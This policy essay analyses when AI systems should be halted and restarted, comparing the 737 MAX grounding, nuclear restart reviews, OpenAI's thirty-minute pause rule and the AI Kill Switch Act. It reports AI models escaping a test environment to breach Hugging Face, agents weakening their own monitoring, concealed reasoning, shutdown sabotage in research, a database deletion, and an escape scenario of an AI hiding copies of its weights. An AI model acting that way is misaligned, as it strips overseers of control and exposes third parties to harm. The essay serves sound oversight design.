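Turning off a widely used AI model is a drastic step for a government to take against a company and its customers. Supporters of an attribution requirement can argue that the government should have this power only on narrow grounds, so that officials can't use any alarming headline as a pretext. If an official must present evidence that an AI acted outside human direction, the company can contest a specific finding and a court can review it. In two runs of the RAND exercise, participants discussing shutdown switches for networked products also discussed security and civil rights.

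The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026 shows why people worry. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had just released one of them, Fable 5, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then applied export controls to the model, the first time the government had used them on an AI model. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order came three days after the model's release.

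An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, objects that such a process lets private companies' unvalidated claims decide public outcomes, and calls for an institution to test those claims. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that five senators wrote to the administration in August to ask what standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The question is fair, and the senators should not have had to ask it two months after the event.

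The complaint about the June order was that nobody knew the standard. A published trigger based on severity or behaviour would meet that complaint just as well as an attribution requirement. Attribution is also probably not the easiest standard for a court to apply, because a judge, like a duty officer, can count deaths more easily than decide whether an agent acted outside human direction.

A high bar also protects people who depend on AI. If officials could halt a model after any serious incident, a clinic in another state could lose its scheduling agent because of a blackout that turned out to have nothing to do with AI. The RAND players expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. This is a good reason for caution, but requiring proof that the AI acted on its own protects these people haphazardly.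 The clinic would lose its agent if the AI in the blackout had acted alone but keep it if a gang had been directing the AI, even though it needs the agent just as much in either case. A narrower halt would let the clinic keep its agent in both cases.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had to decide whether to halt a product before they knew what was wrong with it. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left the model in service but ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals for responding if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. MCAS was software meant to prevent stalls by pushing the aircraft's nose down. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all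 157 people on board.

The next day, China grounded all 96 of its aircraft of this type, and Indonesia soon announced its own grounding, as Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported. The Chinese regulator had very little evidence. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes its reasoning that both aircraft were newly delivered and both crashed during takeoff, so the accidents had "some degree of similarity".

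The FAA waited until March 13, by which time more than 40 other countries had banned flights. Two weeks later, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended the delay to a Senate subcommittee. He said the agency had reviewed flight data and pilots' reports from US operators and found no basis for a grounding, and that foreign regulators had offered no data that would justify one (Elwell 2019, *The State of Airline Safety*). On March 13, investigators in Ethiopia reported new evidence from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff. This evidence and refined satellite tracking of the flight path together suggested similarities with the Lion Air crash, and the FAA grounded the fleet that day.

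Elwell's best argument to the senators was that the United States and Canada may have been the last to ground the aircraft, but they were the first to do it "with data, for cause and purpose". Eno Center for Transportation's *Congress Questions Officials on Boeing 737 MAX and FAA Regulations* (2019) explains that a regulator with a definite reason for a grounding has a test for ending it. Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019) reports that officials from countries that had already grounded the aircraft were calling the FAA for its data, because they would need it to let the aircraft fly again. Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, went further and told another Senate hearing that there had been "no factual basis" for a grounding before March 13, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*.

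The evidence before March 13 was mixed. A later review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, found that the FAA received preliminary flight data on March 11, but that the data weren't specific enough to compare with the Lion Air records. Officials were also hearing reports about the aircraft's configuration that suggested MCAS might not be involved.

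But the same review suggests there was a factual basis. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation, because the two crashes looked similar to them. Wallace reported in 2023, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, that officials at headquarters and in the agency's Seattle office decided to wait for better data.

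On March 12, one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk to the fleet at over 13 times the FAA's guideline. Shepardson reports in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* that an official at the time took this to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. If the risk was even over that period, the chance of an accident during a three-day wait was about 1.4%. The true figure for the American delay was presumably lower, since much of the world's fleet was already grounded. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers never formally reviewed it, because detailed flight data were lacking. The demand for better evidence therefore held up both the grounding and the best estimate of the risk of waiting.

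The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its typical processes, but that these were outdated. No MAX crashed during the wait. The grounding then lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so starting it three days earlier would have added little to that cost. If the two crashes had turned out to be unrelated, an early grounding would have been a mistake, but regulators could have ended it once they knew.

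Elwell's point about lifting a grounding is right, but it doesn't follow that regulators must have the reason on the first day. When China suspended flights, it also announced its condition for resuming them. CGTN's *China to suspend commercial flights of Boeing 737 Max 8 jets* (2019) quotes the regulator's promise to contact the FAA and Boeing, and to resume flights once it was convinced the aircraft was safe. That condition was vague, and China needed other people's data to meet it, but the investigation went on just as well with the aircraft grounded.

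The FAA didn't wait for attribution in the strict sense either. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that grounded the fleet, cites only the "possibility of a shared cause" that needed further investigation. The law behind it requires a finding that an air safety emergency calls for immediate action, and doesn't mention cause. China and the United States both halted flights because of similarities between two crashes, but differed over how good the evidence of similarity had to be. The order took effect immediately and gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, which suggests that a government can let companies contest a halt without first establishing the cause of the incident.

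The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Its administrator said that the FAA had grounded the model within hours. The FAA explained that the order covered only the 171 aircraft with that door-plug configuration. Later inspections found serious problems with Boeing's quality control, but the agency hadn't needed to know about them to act. It could act quickly and precisely because anyone could see which part had failed. The equivalent in the hospital case would be knowing which agent sent the commands, but not yet who or what had prompted it to.

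Delay is less dangerous when grounding aircraft than when halting AI agents. A crashed aircraft does no further harm while investigators study it, whereas the agents in the hospital case are still issuing commands. Grounding is also easier in some ways, because the FAA could let every MAX already in the air continue to its next planned landing. An engineer may have no similarly safe point at which to halt an agent that is midway through restoring a hospital's records.

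## The case for halting first and establishing the cause before restart

China treated stopping and restarting as separate decisions when it grounded the 737 MAX on thin evidence and announced a condition for letting it fly again. The intermediate view applies the same separation to AI. Officials need little evidence for a short, narrow halt and more for a long or wide one. Somebody must understand the cause before the system returns to normal use, so it stays off while the cause is unknown.

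Suppose that halting an agent causes a loss of service worth C and prevents harm H if that agent is responsible. The halt is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is responsible exceeds C divided by H. If the loss from halting one maintenance agent for an hour is a hundredth of the harm the halt might prevent, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough. If the loss from halting a whole model for a month is half the harm, officials need to be more than 50% sure. No one will have exact figures at first, but the loss grows with the length and scope of the halt, and investigators usually learn more over time, so it makes sense to ask them for more evidence later.

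### A procedure in four stages

Someone drafting a rule on this basis might divide it into the stages below. The time limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Who decides | What they must show | When the halt lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of one agent, account or workload | A duty officer at the operator, the developer or the affected network | Severe harm or abnormal behaviour, and some link to that agent | After 24 hours, or once someone shows that the alarm was false |
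| Extension to a week, or to similar agents | A senior incident team, including someone with no stake in the product's revenue | Evidence that makes the link probable, and that the halt will prevent more harm than it causes | After seven days, unless the team renews it on new evidence |
| Wide halt of a model or provider | A government official, subject to review by a court | Severe harm that is continuing or imminent, and reasons why a narrower halt would fail | After 30 days, unless the official renews it on new evidence |
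| Restart | Two reviewers who must agree, or an independent panel after a wide halt | What caused the incident, that someone has fixed it, and that the safeguards now work | Remaining restrictions end when the reviewers approve |

If a halt expires before the cause is found, the agent should not return directly to full operation. It could return in a restricted mode, able to read files but needing a person's approval for every command, until the restart review is complete. Otherwise the agent would resume full operation whenever an investigation outlasted the halt, and the requirement to find the cause would have no effect. Requiring new evidence at each renewal prevents an official from extending a one-day pause to a year by renewing it daily on the same hunch.

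In the hospital case, a duty officer at nine o'clock could stop the maintenance agents on one hospital's network because of the thousands of unexplained commands. The officer could not stop the same model for an accountant in another state. By the next morning, the incident team would have to match the commands to the failures or let the agents back in restricted form. The pause itself would help with this. If records kept disappearing at hospitals that had stopped their agents, the agents would look less likely to be responsible. (They would not be in the clear, since an agent can leave a scheduled command behind.)

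If failures were spreading across the country, an official could skip the earlier stages and order a wide halt, provided there was evidence that stopping individual agents wouldn't work.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule for when to pause model activity in August 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity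 unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the engineer who wants to continue an important experiment, whereas normally the one who wants to stop it has to persuade everyone else that something is wrong. If the teams are still arguing after half an hour, they should pause. This is a behaviour trigger because nobody has to establish why the model crossed the boundary.

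The announcement does not define a false positive. Suppose the monitor flags an agent for using a stolen password to enter a restricted server. If the monitor misread the log and the agent never entered, the alert was false. It is less clear whether the alert was false if an engineer told the agent to enter, or if the agent entered unprompted and did no damage. If an engineer's instruction makes the alert false, the rule depends on attribution again, and responders have 30 minutes to find out who directed the agent. They also have to be sure that the instruction came from the engineer and not from an intruder using the engineer's account. A narrower definition would avoid this by counting an alert as false only if the agent crossed no boundary, or if someone with authority had recorded permission beforehand. Responders could then check a record instead of judging anyone's intentions.

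They also need to be careful about treating a model's written reasoning as conclusive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that research by Anthropic and others has found such reasoning is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

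The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern, and the responders then have their own 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour. The responders might also be asleep. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes plans to terminate evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond within "a short period of time", but doesn't give a figure. Stopping when nobody responds would be consistent with the rest of the rule.

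The same report describes OpenAI's plans to define which behaviours require escalation and what response each severity level requires. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. During training, separate thresholds would determine whether staff contain the problem immediately, correct it while training continues, or fix it before the next run. OpenAI would also decide who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it.

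A severity scale can fail, though, if staff or monitors grade an incident too low. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that two cases of agents weakening OpenAI's own monitoring did not receive the rating that pages its security team. Zorz also reports that nothing stopped either run automatically and that OpenAI still had no satisfying explanation for them.

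Monitoring also uses substantial computing power, whether or not anything goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. In August the requirement covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and evaluations, if they involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also covered all internal tool use by a more capable model, Astra. A mistaken pause in those settings delays OpenAI's own research. OpenAI later extended misalignment monitoring to tool use in Astra's external deployment, where a pause could interrupt a customer relying on the model for something urgent. The burden of proof that suits an experiment may be too strict there, at least for pauses longer than an hour or two.

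### Choosing between Gruetzemacher's two tracks

OpenAI's rule applies the same deadline whatever caused the alert. Gruetzemacher's framework would make the response depend on the cause from the beginning. It first separates incidents in which regaining control is impossible, which people can only try to prevent, from those in which it is extremely costly. It then divides the costly ones into accidental and adversarial loss of control, with three classes of response for each.

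| Class | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no effect on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against the system |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
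| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, severed cross-border connections | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

The classes follow similar logic to the arithmetic above. Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is on the scale of the damage the measures would do. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, while Class 2 measures could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Circuit-breakers work from thresholds set beforehand, so nobody has to authorise them at the time. Each step up the adversarial track needs approval at a higher level, as in the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Class 2 requires very high confidence and the highest political authority.

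But responders can't choose a column without some attribution. They have to know whether the AI is trying to undermine human control, and they must already have ruled out a human attacker, because the framework covers only loss of control. Gruetzemacher's examples show how hard this could be. In one kind of accidental incident, the combined behaviour of AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure resembles a deliberate attack, although none of the systems has such a strategy. An engineer watching substations disconnect would see much the same thing in an accident as in an attack.

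The paper does not cover detection or verification. It acknowledges that distinguishing accidental from adversarial incidents is important and that it does not address how to do so. That is a reasonable limit for a short paper, but it leaves out the decision officials would face first.

The staged procedure could avoid this problem for smaller incidents. Responders could use a circuit-breaker whatever the cause appears to be, and decide whether the incident was accidental only when someone asks to reset it. Two of Gruetzemacher's design choices would help. If the breaker is compromised, the system should be left disconnected, and after an accidental incident it should restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay there until people have verified that the threat is gone. A wrong first guess would then waste time, but it would not put a hostile system back on the network unless the verification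 also failed.

Halting first and establishing the cause before restart won't work for the largest halts. A hospital can keep a maintenance agent off for a week while engineers read logs, but shutting down a country's networks for that long would cause serious harm. Officials considering Class 1 or Class 2 measures will therefore need a good guess about the cause much sooner.

### The review before a reactor restarts

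Nuclear regulators have used a restart condition of this kind for decades. An automatic reactor shutdown, called a trip, needs no diagnosis, but restarting the reactor does. In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), usually known as Generic Letter 83-28, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators to have programmes ensuring that the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart".

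The letter followed two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal at Unit 1, but the breakers that should have opened stuck closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. According to *Fission Stories #106* (Lochbaum, 2012), control-room indicators and computer data showed that the breakers had failed, but the staff didn't realise it and restarted the plant. Three days later the breakers stuck again, and about 30 seconds passed before an operator shut the reactor down. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

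NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists what a review should establish before anyone authorises a restart:

- the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events
- that staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause
- that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits
- that the review has uncovered no new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

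The review team's leader should be a manager at shift-supervisor level or above who holds or has held a senior operator's licence. A second reviewer should have engineering training in how the plant behaves during such events. Either can block the restart until a committee has examined the trip, and the plant must preserve the physical evidence for an independent assessment.

Checking the safety systems separately from the cause would have helped at Salem. The low water explained the trip signal on February 22, and someone satisfied with that explanation could have missed the more dangerous fact that the breakers had not responded to the signal. In the hospital case, reviewers should likewise check whether the monitors flagged the first abnormal command and whether the stop command stopped every agent. They could do both without learning who gave the agents their orders.

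Like Salem, OpenAI restarted prematurely. According to its report, the company blocked the routes that agents had used to compromise an internal service, then resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, 2026. The next day, agents reached the internet through another vulnerability in the same service.

A review also needs records. NRC's *Issue 75* explains that plants had to be able to record and display enough data to diagnose a shutdown before restarting. AI operators would need logs that the agents can't alter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that tools for observing AI should count as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The NRC's guidelines also have reviewers compare a plant's response with the safety analysis report, and people reviewing an AI incident would have nothing like that report, even with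 good logs.

### If nobody finds the cause

Taken literally, a requirement to understand the cause could make some halts permanent. In the MJ Rathbun case, even the operator's testimony didn't establish the cause. Keeping one such agent off indefinitely would be a small loss, but it would be a very large loss to do the same to a widely used model because investigators couldn't settle a question about its intentions.

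The nuclear rule covers cases where the cause can't be established. Under Salem's revised procedures, which the NRC accepted, if the staff can't positively determine why a trip happened, there is an investigation and the station's review committee examines the results. An unexplained trip therefore moves the restart decision to more senior and more independent people, but doesn't automatically keep the reactor shut down.

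AI reviewers could do something similar, and could be more precise about which part of the cause they need to know. If a gang was running the agents through stolen accounts, the hospitals need to know which accounts were stolen and how, but they can restart before the police identify anyone in the gang. If two explanations remain possible, reviewers can require safeguards that would work under both. For example, removing an agent's access to substations makes it safer whether its earlier commands came from a gang or from its own reasoning.

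Experiments can also provide evidence when an explanation is missing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then used those failures to build new tests. A developer that can reproduce a failure can check whether a change stops it, even without fully understanding its cause. In August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. It had restored other research workloads one at a time.

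These alternatives weaken the view. Once a committee may approve a restart without knowing the cause, the strict condition becomes a matter of judgement, and an AI that hides its reasons well could benefit. This is most worrying for adversarial loss of control. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices, with a program that revives it when news reports suggest that people are relaxing containment measures. Even if the system passed a test on the original servers, those copies could still be dangerous. The surest protection is to keep some of the measures in place indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher thinks people would be tempted to lift them.

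### The pressure for a convenient explanation

Every day of a halt costs money, so an explanation that would end it quickly is attractive. A developer might blame a badly worded instruction, which it can fix within hours, instead of something the model learned in training, which could take months to fix. This can happen without anyone lying, because investigators under pressure can stop at the first explanation that fits.

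The investigation at Salem could have stopped at several points. A part in the breakers had stuck, and the NRC traced the sticking to wear from improper maintenance. Lochbaum adds that the breakers had also failed in January, after which workers applied an unapproved lubricant that may have made the problem worse. If the plant had stopped at the stuck part, it would have replaced the part and gone on maintaining the new one badly. Similarly, "the agent misread its instructions" may be a true explanation that leaves the underlying cause in place.

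One safeguard is to test what the explanation predicts. If bad wording caused the agents to delete patient records, engineers should be able to reproduce the deletion in a copy of the system with that wording and prevent it with better wording. If the agents still delete records after the change, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A passing test is weaker evidence, since the model may have recognised it as a test.

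Another approach is to take the restart decision away from the people who want the system back. For serious reactor shutdowns, an NRC manual provides for an oversight panel, and a senior official at the regulator decides whether to approve the restart. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers misbehaving and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. They would need broad access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. OpenAI says METR and Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

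Outside review makes it harder to maintain a convenient explanation, but it also takes longer and costs more, which adds to the pressure to restart early. Experts told Forlini that the computing alone for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI can afford that, but a hospital that had to pay a comparable amount before restarting a few maintenance agents would probably go without them, or buy another company's agents and learn nothing about what went wrong.

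## How laws and bills write cause into the trigger

Companies can write pause and restart rules for their own systems, but a government needs legal authority to stop someone else's. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Only some of its triggers depend on the cause of an incident.

The bill is not law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

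It would apply only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In the hospital case, an order would therefore go to the model's developer, or perhaps to a very large seller of agents, but not to a hospital.

The Secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would have to comply while it appealed, and could be liable for up to $20 million a day if it refused. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so nobody would have to establish the cause before the system ran again. But the company would have to keep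 the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), which would preserve some of the evidence.

### Four kinds of covered incident

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of "covered incident" that would permit an order, and each requires officials to know something different about the cause.

The least demanding is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system. The wording names no actor, so it makes no difference whether the agent ignored the instruction, a criminal blocked it or an employee pulled out a cable. It doesn't require any harm either. But someone must already have tried to stop the system, so this ground can support a second halt and never the first. In the hospital case, a duty officer could send a stop command at nine o'clock. If the agents kept running, the Secretary might have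 a ground for an order within minutes, with the cause still unknown. (Lawyers might dispute whether stopping a few agents counts as shutting down the system, or whether a command that merely got lost counts as interference.)

The severity ground, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, applies only if the conduct that caused the harm was "unintended by a developer or operator". Officials would have to establish what the developer and the operator each intended, as well as the number of deaths or the amount of damage.

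Another ground is that the AI system itself conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. This ground is met if an agent deletes the log of its commands, even on a criminal's instructions, but not if the criminal deletes the log by hand. Investigators would need to know which of them deleted the log, but not who was directing the agent. The ground works as a behaviour trigger as long as officials rely on concealed actions. If they relied on concealed "intentions", they would have to guess at the system's purpose again.

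The remaining ground is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

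An engineer could recognise most of these examples from logs. But they follow the words "including with respect to", and it is unclear whether each is enough alone or counts only if the system was also pursuing an unintended goal. If each is enough, this ground is a list of behaviour triggers. Otherwise, officials must work out the system's goal, though a court might let them infer it from the behaviour.

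Either way, the definition is much broader than the one Gruetzemacher adopts, because it applies no matter how hard regaining control would be. The coding assistant that deleted a production database against instructions might qualify, if its developer were large enough, even though people contained the incident quickly.

### When the operator is the attacker

Suppose an operator uses a fleet of agents to attack a power grid, and the model's developer did not intend the attack. The bill's phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" can be read two ways. If it requires only that one of them did not intend the conduct, the bill covers the attack. If it requires that neither intended it, the bill does not cover the attack, and the Secretary could not use the severity ground even after a thousand deaths.

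Reading the phrase as "either" seems better suited to an emergency power, but it has an odd result for loss of control, where the bill uses nearly the same words. Suppose a power company orders its agent to disconnect a city, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous commands. The agent is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend and has disobeyed an instruction about critical infrastructure, so the government could shut down a model for behaving safely. A court could avoid this by reading the phrase as "neither", but the trigger would then not cover the attacking operator. It could also read the phrase one way for severity and the other way for loss of control, though courts usually presume that a phrase keeps its meaning throughout a statute.

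News coverage has made the bill look simpler than it is. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, without mentioning the operator. That definition would plainly cover the attack on the grid.

The bill doesn't define "operator". Elsewhere it refers to "each operator or user", which suggests two different groups, but someone who pays for access to a model and builds an agent on it could belong to both. The distinction matters because a user's intentions are irrelevant to the definitions. If a criminal takes over a hospital's agent through a stolen account, the agent is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the hospital intended. Under the bill's wording, this would count as a loss of control even though a human attacker is directing every step, so the bill doesn't strictly require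 that an AI acted on its own.

The table shows how the bill would apply to five cases, assuming that the system and the company are large enough to qualify and that there was no concealment or interference with a shutdown.

| Case | Could the Secretary order a halt before mass harm? | After ten deaths or $100 million in damage? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pursues a goal of its own | Yes, as loss of control | Yes |
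| An outsider misuses a hosted model through a hospital's account | Probably, since neither the developer nor the hospital intended the goal | Yes |
| An operator uses its own deployment to attack | Only if "or" means "either" | Only if "or" means "either" |
| A software bug makes an AI-run dispatch service send ambulances to the wrong addresses | Probably not, since the system's goal is unchanged | Probably, if the dispatching counts as the AI's conduct |
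| A faulty database update causes an outage without AI | No | No |

The outsider's case is harder if the criminal opens an account instead of stealing one, because the criminal may then be an operator. A model's goal is also unclear when it only answers questions. A model that writes malware for a criminal could be pursuing the criminal's goal or the developer's general goal of helping users. The bug is more likely to qualify than it first appears, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so ordinary code in the dispatch service could be part of the system.

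If the attacking operator's agents hid their activity from the developer's monitors, the Secretary could order a halt on that ground, whatever the operator intended. An attacker who left all activity in the logs might therefore be less likely to face a halt order than one who tried to hide it.

Without a mention of intention, the severity ground could cover a lawful military operation in which an AI system did exactly what its operator wanted. But a drafter could exclude such operations by limiting the ground to conduct that is "unintended or unlawful", and the Secretary would no longer need to know whether the operator was a victim or the attacker.

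### An incident that "has occurred"

The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding that an incident "has occurred". The Secretary might have to be nearly certain, think it more likely than not, or have reasonable grounds to suspect it. In the hospital case, reasonable grounds might exist by nine o'clock, but a finding that loss of control was more likely than an attack or a bad update could take days. The trigger could therefore be fairly fast or very slow, depending on who is Secretary and how strictly the appeals court reviews the first order.

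The past tense also rules out an order based on risk alone. The bill uses the phrase "evidence of a credible risk" only in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' controls. A company might have to build a way of slowing down a dangerous model, but the Secretary couldn't order the company to use it until an incident had happened. This matters little for concealment or loss of control, since neither requires harm, but it could matter a great deal for an attack by an operator, where the only available ground may be the one that requires ten deaths.

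The bill's supporters describe a broader power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a solution to the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the June order against Anthropic. It also presents the bill as a solution for any future case where a deployed model goes rogue or has "insufficient guardrails". In the same announcement, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes a power to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

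However, the four grounds do not include weak guardrails. The bypass that led to the June order had caused no deaths, and the model had apparently neither resisted a shutdown nor pursued a goal of its own. The bill would therefore probably not have given the Secretary the power to issue that order, even though the sponsors cite it as a reason for the bill.

The Commerce Department did have that power under export law, and didn't need an incident to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a standard but leave the export power in place, so an official who couldn't prove a covered incident had occurred could still try an export order.

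### The exclusion of testing

None of the four grounds applies to events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat of that breach would not appear to trigger the new power, because OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach also involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

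A government lawyer could reasonably reply that OpenAI's evaluation wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is hardly controlled once the agents have left it for the internet. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it doesn't define but which surely covers the evaluation.

Some exclusion for tests is necessary. Researchers such as those at Palisade deliberately create situations in which a model might sabotage its own shutdown. If every successful sabotage counted as a covered incident, developers would have to report their own safety research to the government, and some would do less of it. But the agents in the Hugging Face breach were also being tested, and the breach affected people who were not part of the test. An exclusion limited to events whose effects stay inside the test environment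 would protect the research while keeping the breach a covered incident.

### Risk and looser causation in Europe and California

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission doesn't have to show that harm has occurred or that the model acted on its own. The Act's preamble lists both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control among the relevant risks, so the Commission could also act in the case of the operator who attacks the grid.

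This power has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. But it is a power for regulating dangerous products, and it would be of little use in the first hours of an incident, because evaluating a model takes time and the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" governs reports rather than halts. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The definition applies regardless of anyone's intention. If an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor then gives the wrong treatment and the patient dies, the system may have led to the death indirectly.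 Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act also sets a standard of proof for high-risk systems, whose main rules the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If the American bill had a similar phrase, the Secretary would know how sure to be of the cause.

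California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It gives nobody the power to order a halt. Besides the theft of weights, its definition covers:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
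- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

In SB 53, the importance of cause depends on the type of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If the harm comes from a chemical or biological weapon, expert-level help from the model is enough, and the attacker will normally be human. If it comes from a cyberattack, the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. This part of the definition might therefore exclude a gang's attack on hospitals if the gang closely supervised its AI agents, but would include the same attack if the agents ran unattended.

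A duty to report can reasonably have a looser trigger than a power to halt, but the AI Kill Switch Act uses one definition for both. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could order a halt after the same kind of incident. A developer that believed its customer had intended the harm could conclude that it had nothing to report. Officials would then lack the records they needed to check whether the developer was right.

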